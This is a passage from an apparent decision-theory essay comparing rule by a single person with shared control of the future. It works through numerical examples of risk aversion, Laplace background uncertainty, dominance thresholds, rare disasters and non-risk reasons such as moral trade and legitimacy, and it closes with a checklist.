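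A near tie also makes the chance that we are effectively alone matter more. If the background is otherwise very wide, a person with r(p) = p² keeps shared control once that chance exceeds 20 per cent, compared with 63 per cent in the running example. Even the bottom of Sandberg and colleagues' range, 39 per cent, is high enough for her risk aversion to settle the choice in favour of shared control.

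Her caution lowers expected value by only 1 unit here. But when the options are this close, a small mistake about expected value can change which one is better. If the ruler's chance of success were 48 per cent instead of 50, shared control would be better on average, and she wouldn't need to be cautious to prefer it.

Rare disasters are harder to cancel for a different reason. Suppose λ is 1,000. If an outcome lowers the total by 5,040, any very low total becomes about 154 times as likely, since exp(5.04) ≈ 154. Because that outcome has a 0.001 chance of happening, it adds about 15 per cent to the probability of such totals. The ruler's usual gain of 20 removes only about 2 per cent, so on balance he makes every very low total about 13 per cent more likely. The two effects don't cancel until λ reaches 2,175.

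If the disaster is rarer and worse, the background has to be larger still. A 0.0001 chance of a future worth −50,000 lowers the ruler's expected value by about as much as a 0.001 chance of one worth −5,000, but the threshold rises almost tenfold, to about 21,400. Someone worried about the very worst things a ruler might do therefore has a risk-based reason for sharing control that a moderately large background does not cancel.

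Whether she has that reason depends on her attitude to risk. A person with r(p) = p² chooses the possibly atrocious ruler even with no background, because she scores him at −5,000 + 0.999² × 5,060, or about 49.9. With r(p) = p³ she still chooses him, at 44.8. His score falls just below 40 only with r(p) = p⁴. These rules give extra weight to bad outcomes according to their rank, which can't add much weight to an outcome with a chance of one in a thousand.

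Someone with the exponential utility function −exp(−v/1,000) has the opposite pattern. She values the original ruler as much as a guaranteed 48.7, so she prefers him to 40. But she values the possibly atrocious ruler at about −85, which is worse than an empty future, and adding a Laplace background with λ below 1,000 doesn't change her preferences. Saying that someone is risk-averse is therefore too vague to support an argument about atrocities, because a person can be cautious about ordinary gambles and barely react to a remote catastrophe, or the reverse.

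If the disaster is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it can decide which option has the higher expected value. Suppose the ruler has a 0.001 chance of bringing about an outcome worth −50,000. The expected value of his rule is then only about 10, and shared control is better on average solely because of that possibility. As with tiny chances of a superb future, dominance requires much wider background uncertainty. Shared control dominates only if λ is at least about 22,400. Below that, dominance alone doesn't rule out either choice, so someone who refuses to let a one-in-a-thousand chance decide the matter may still pick the ruler.

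It is difficult to make a general policy of refusing to let small chances decide what we do. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that a blanket refusal to give up sure goods for tiny chances of vastly greater ones conflicts with three very plausible principles. He recommends an intermediate position on which preferences between such options are sometimes incomplete.

### The same result for people who like risk

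Some people might prefer the risk of a single ruler because they regard a mediocre future as a tragic waste and want to gamble on a near-best one, even at unfavourable odds. Orthodox expected utility theory permits even extreme preferences of this sort. In an example from Tarsney, it doesn't require a person to save 1,000 lives for certain rather than take a 0.01 chance of saving 1,001.

The rule r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² scores an option by the expected value of the better of two independent draws, whereas p² uses the worse draw. In the fourth variant with no background, a person with this rule scores the ruler at ¾ × 100 = 75 and shared control at 55, so she chooses the ruler and gives up 5 units of expected value for a chance at 100. Once λ exceeds about 120, she chooses shared control. Once λ reaches 248, shared control dominates, so nobody who respects dominance may choose the ruler.

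The threshold follows from the earlier theorem by reversing the scale of value, which turns falling below a given level into rising above it and leaves a symmetric background unchanged. Giving up the ruler for a guaranteed 55 means gaining 55 or losing 45. The riskiness index of this gamble, about 248, is the exact threshold for a Laplace background.

Reflection also swaps the two tails, so ruling out the daring choice requires a chance that value elsewhere is extraordinarily good, not a chance that it is terrible, as ruling out the cautious choice did.

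This has an odd consequence for people who feel sure about what other civilisations are like. Suppose, ignoring the independent differences, that an optimist expects 1,000 of them in the exponential model and is certain that their average value is 20. For her, a guaranteed 55 from shared control dominates the ruler, so she can't gamble on him out of daring. But the ruler doesn't dominate a guaranteed 40, so dominance permits her to refuse him out of caution. The reverse holds for a pessimist who is certain that the average is −20. She can't refuse the ruler when shared control gives 40, but she can gamble on him when it gives 55.

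The reply from value elsewhere is therefore not an argument for concentrated control. Wide, independent uncertainty about value elsewhere brings both risk-averse and risk-seeking people closer to maximising expected value, but it doesn't determine which option has the higher expected value. Will MacAskill says he is surprised by how many people disagree with him and think that even a world under one person would have quite a good chance of a near-best future. In the running example, that disagreement determines which option is better if it moves the ruler's chance of success from 50 per cent to below 40. Estimating the number of distant civilisations can't settle the question unless those civilisations provide evidence about rulers here.

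### Expected-value arguments that sound like caution

Many people who describe their worry about a single ruler as risk aversion may instead think that one-person rule has lower expected value than shared control. Uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe can cancel the reason based on risk aversion, but it only reinforces the reason based on expected value.

Someone might object to the ruler with a severe downside because a terrible future is much worse than a wonderful one is good. This is a claim about value, though it sounds like an aversion to risk. If the bad future is worth −200 instead of −100, the ruler's expected value is 75 − 50 = 25, well below shared control's 40. Shared control then dominates once λ reaches about 506. The break-even point is −140, so the objector only needs the bad future to be more than 1.4 times as bad as the good one is good.

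There are several ways to defend such an asymmetry. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* mentions moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness, and views on which goods have an upper limit but bads have no comparable lower one. It might also take fewer resources to create something terrible than something good enough to compensate. Each of these reasons should be reflected in the values assigned to the outcomes. Someone who has already set the bad future at −200 for these reasons needs a separate reason to apply a risk-averse rule as well.

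Uncertain probabilities can mislead in the same way. The possibly atrocious ruler no longer has the higher expected value if the chance of atrocity is above about 0.4 per cent. Suppose someone can't tell whether the chance is 0.1 or 1 per cent and gives each figure equal weight. Her overall estimate is 0.55 per cent, which lowers the ruler's expected value to about 32. She may think she is rejecting him out of caution, when expected value alone would lead her to reject him. The reply from value elsewhere tends to assume a specific probability of disaster, and for rare disasters that estimate is often the weakest part of the argument.

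A risk-neutral reason for sharing power can also look risk-averse when people measure how widely power is spread instead of how good the future is. Suppose the future's value is 100 times the square root of the share of power held by people with the right values. A small share achieves a lot, because those people can trade for resources that others hardly want. If 16 per cent of people have the right values, sharing power equally gives a future worth 40. A ruler chosen at random has a 16 per cent chance of bringing a future worth 100 and otherwise brings one worth nothing, for an expected value of 16. The expected share of power held by people with the right values is 16 per cent either way, and sharing power reduces the variance in that share. Because lower variance in the share raises the expected value of the future, a risk-neutral person also has a reason to share power.

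Disguised arguments can also overstate the case for shared control by treating its outcome as certain. A risk-averse case for sharing power has to include the risks of sharing it, such as threats between rival groups. Suppose shared control gives 50 with a chance of 0.9 and −50 with a chance of 0.1. Its average is still 40, but a person with r(p) = p² scores it at 31, which is 6 ahead of the original ruler instead of 15. The λ at which the ruler dominates falls from 122 to about 104.

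### Reasons that do not depend on risk

Some of the best-known reasons for shared control survive any amount of background uncertainty, because they were never about spread.

One reason that survives is that sharing control can help correct moral errors. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* suggests that a lone dictator could end up surrounded by people who depend on him and won't argue for values he doesn't already hold. Forethought expects most of the gain from mutual criticism to come from going from one powerholder to tens or hundreds.

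Trade between value systems is another reason to share control. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia while total utilitarians settle the other accessible galaxies, and both get nearly everything they want.

Correction and trade both raise the expected value of shared control, so the figure of 40 should include them. If together they add more than 10, shared control has a higher expected value than rule by one person, and wide uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe favours sharing power. The estimates of these benefits are open to dispute, but that uncertainty does not cancel them.

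Legitimacy and fairness work differently. Forethought notes that extreme concentration of power is unfair and that many ways of achieving it, such as coups, are illegitimate. If the wrong of a coup counts as one more bad thing in the world, it lowers the value of the ruler's control in every outcome, and a wrong that subtracts more than 10 would remove his lead. If a coup is instead wrong because it breaks a limit on what anyone may do, that limit isn't part of the sum, and a proof about total value doesn't override it.

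### A checklist for risk-based arguments

1. Do the numbers measure value, or something like power, wealth or galaxies? If they measure resources, convert them to value first. Diminishing returns may then be enough to favour shared control. It is a mistake to count them twice, once in the values and again as risk aversion.

2. Which option has the higher expected value once the risks of both are included? If it is shared control, the argument doesn't need risk aversion, and a wide enough independent background with suitable tails makes shared control dominant. If it is the ruler, the remaining questions decide whether caution can outweigh his lead. People often assume that the reply always favours the ruler because he is the riskier option.

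3. Does the lead depend on a small probability that nobody can estimate well? Try several values and use their weighted average. If shared control comes out ahead, the worry is about expected value. If the ruler stays ahead, the threshold for dominance may still be in the thousands, and 122 is the wrong figure to use.

4. Is the person averse to risk in total value or in the difference she makes? If she cares about the difference, the background has no bearing on her choice, but she has to defend her choice of default and accept that she may choose dominated options. Someone who appeals to the good of the whole universe can't then switch to this attitude to avoid the result.

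5. How wide is the independent part of the background? Compare it with the riskiness index of this particular gamble. The total spread can be misleading, because much of it may come from facts that would also decide how the ruler turns out. If he tends to fail where other civilisations fail, even an unlimited background may leave the cautious case intact.

6. Are the tails thick enough, and is there a real chance that we are alone? A thin lower tail or a small chance of an almost known background can prevent the ruler from dominating. That doesn't make shared control the right choice, because the person's own rule may still favour the ruler.

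7. Which reasons are left if caution drops out? Correction of error and moral trade can still change the expected values, and legitimacy may rule out an option whatever its value. Defeating the argument from risk doesn't defeat any of these.
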